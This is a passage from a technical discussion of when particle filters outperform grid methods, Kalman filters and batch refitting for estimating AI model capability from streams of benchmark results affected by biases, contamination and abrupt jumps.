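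Particles become useful when there are also jumps, one-sided contamination or saturated benchmarks. Even then, if the biases move independently, particles work best for simulating capability alone, because each benchmark's bias can be estimated separately once the path of capability is known. A program can simulate 1,000 paths of capability and keep a grid of 100 values for each of ten biases inside every particle. This takes a million numbers, compared with 10²² for a full grid over capability and all ten biases. A bias that several benchmarks share would have to be simulated along with capability.

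#### Continuous results

A filter has an advantage over batch fitting when results arrive constantly, because it does not reprocess old data. With one result an hour, there are 8,760 updates a year. Refitting the whole record after each result, with 1,000 passes through the data per fit, would take about 38 billion likelihood calculations over the year, while a filter with 10,000 particles would need about 88 million. Hourly capability tests may become practical, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could predict models' results on a set of safety benchmarks from 1 to 3% of the questions.

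A particle filter is the best choice when results are frequent, the state is too large for a grid, and the changes are too abrupt for a Kalman filter. If the state is small, a grid is just as fast. An evaluator who needs a new estimate only once a day can refit the model daily instead.

#### Changing the model

Particle filters also make it easy to try new assumptions. Replacing normal steps with jumps may take only a few lines of code, whereas a Kalman filter might need new formulas. An evaluator who is still unsure how contamination behaves may accept a particle filter's random error in exchange for this flexibility. On a single benchmark, the evaluator can check the new code against a grid, even when the model includes jumps.
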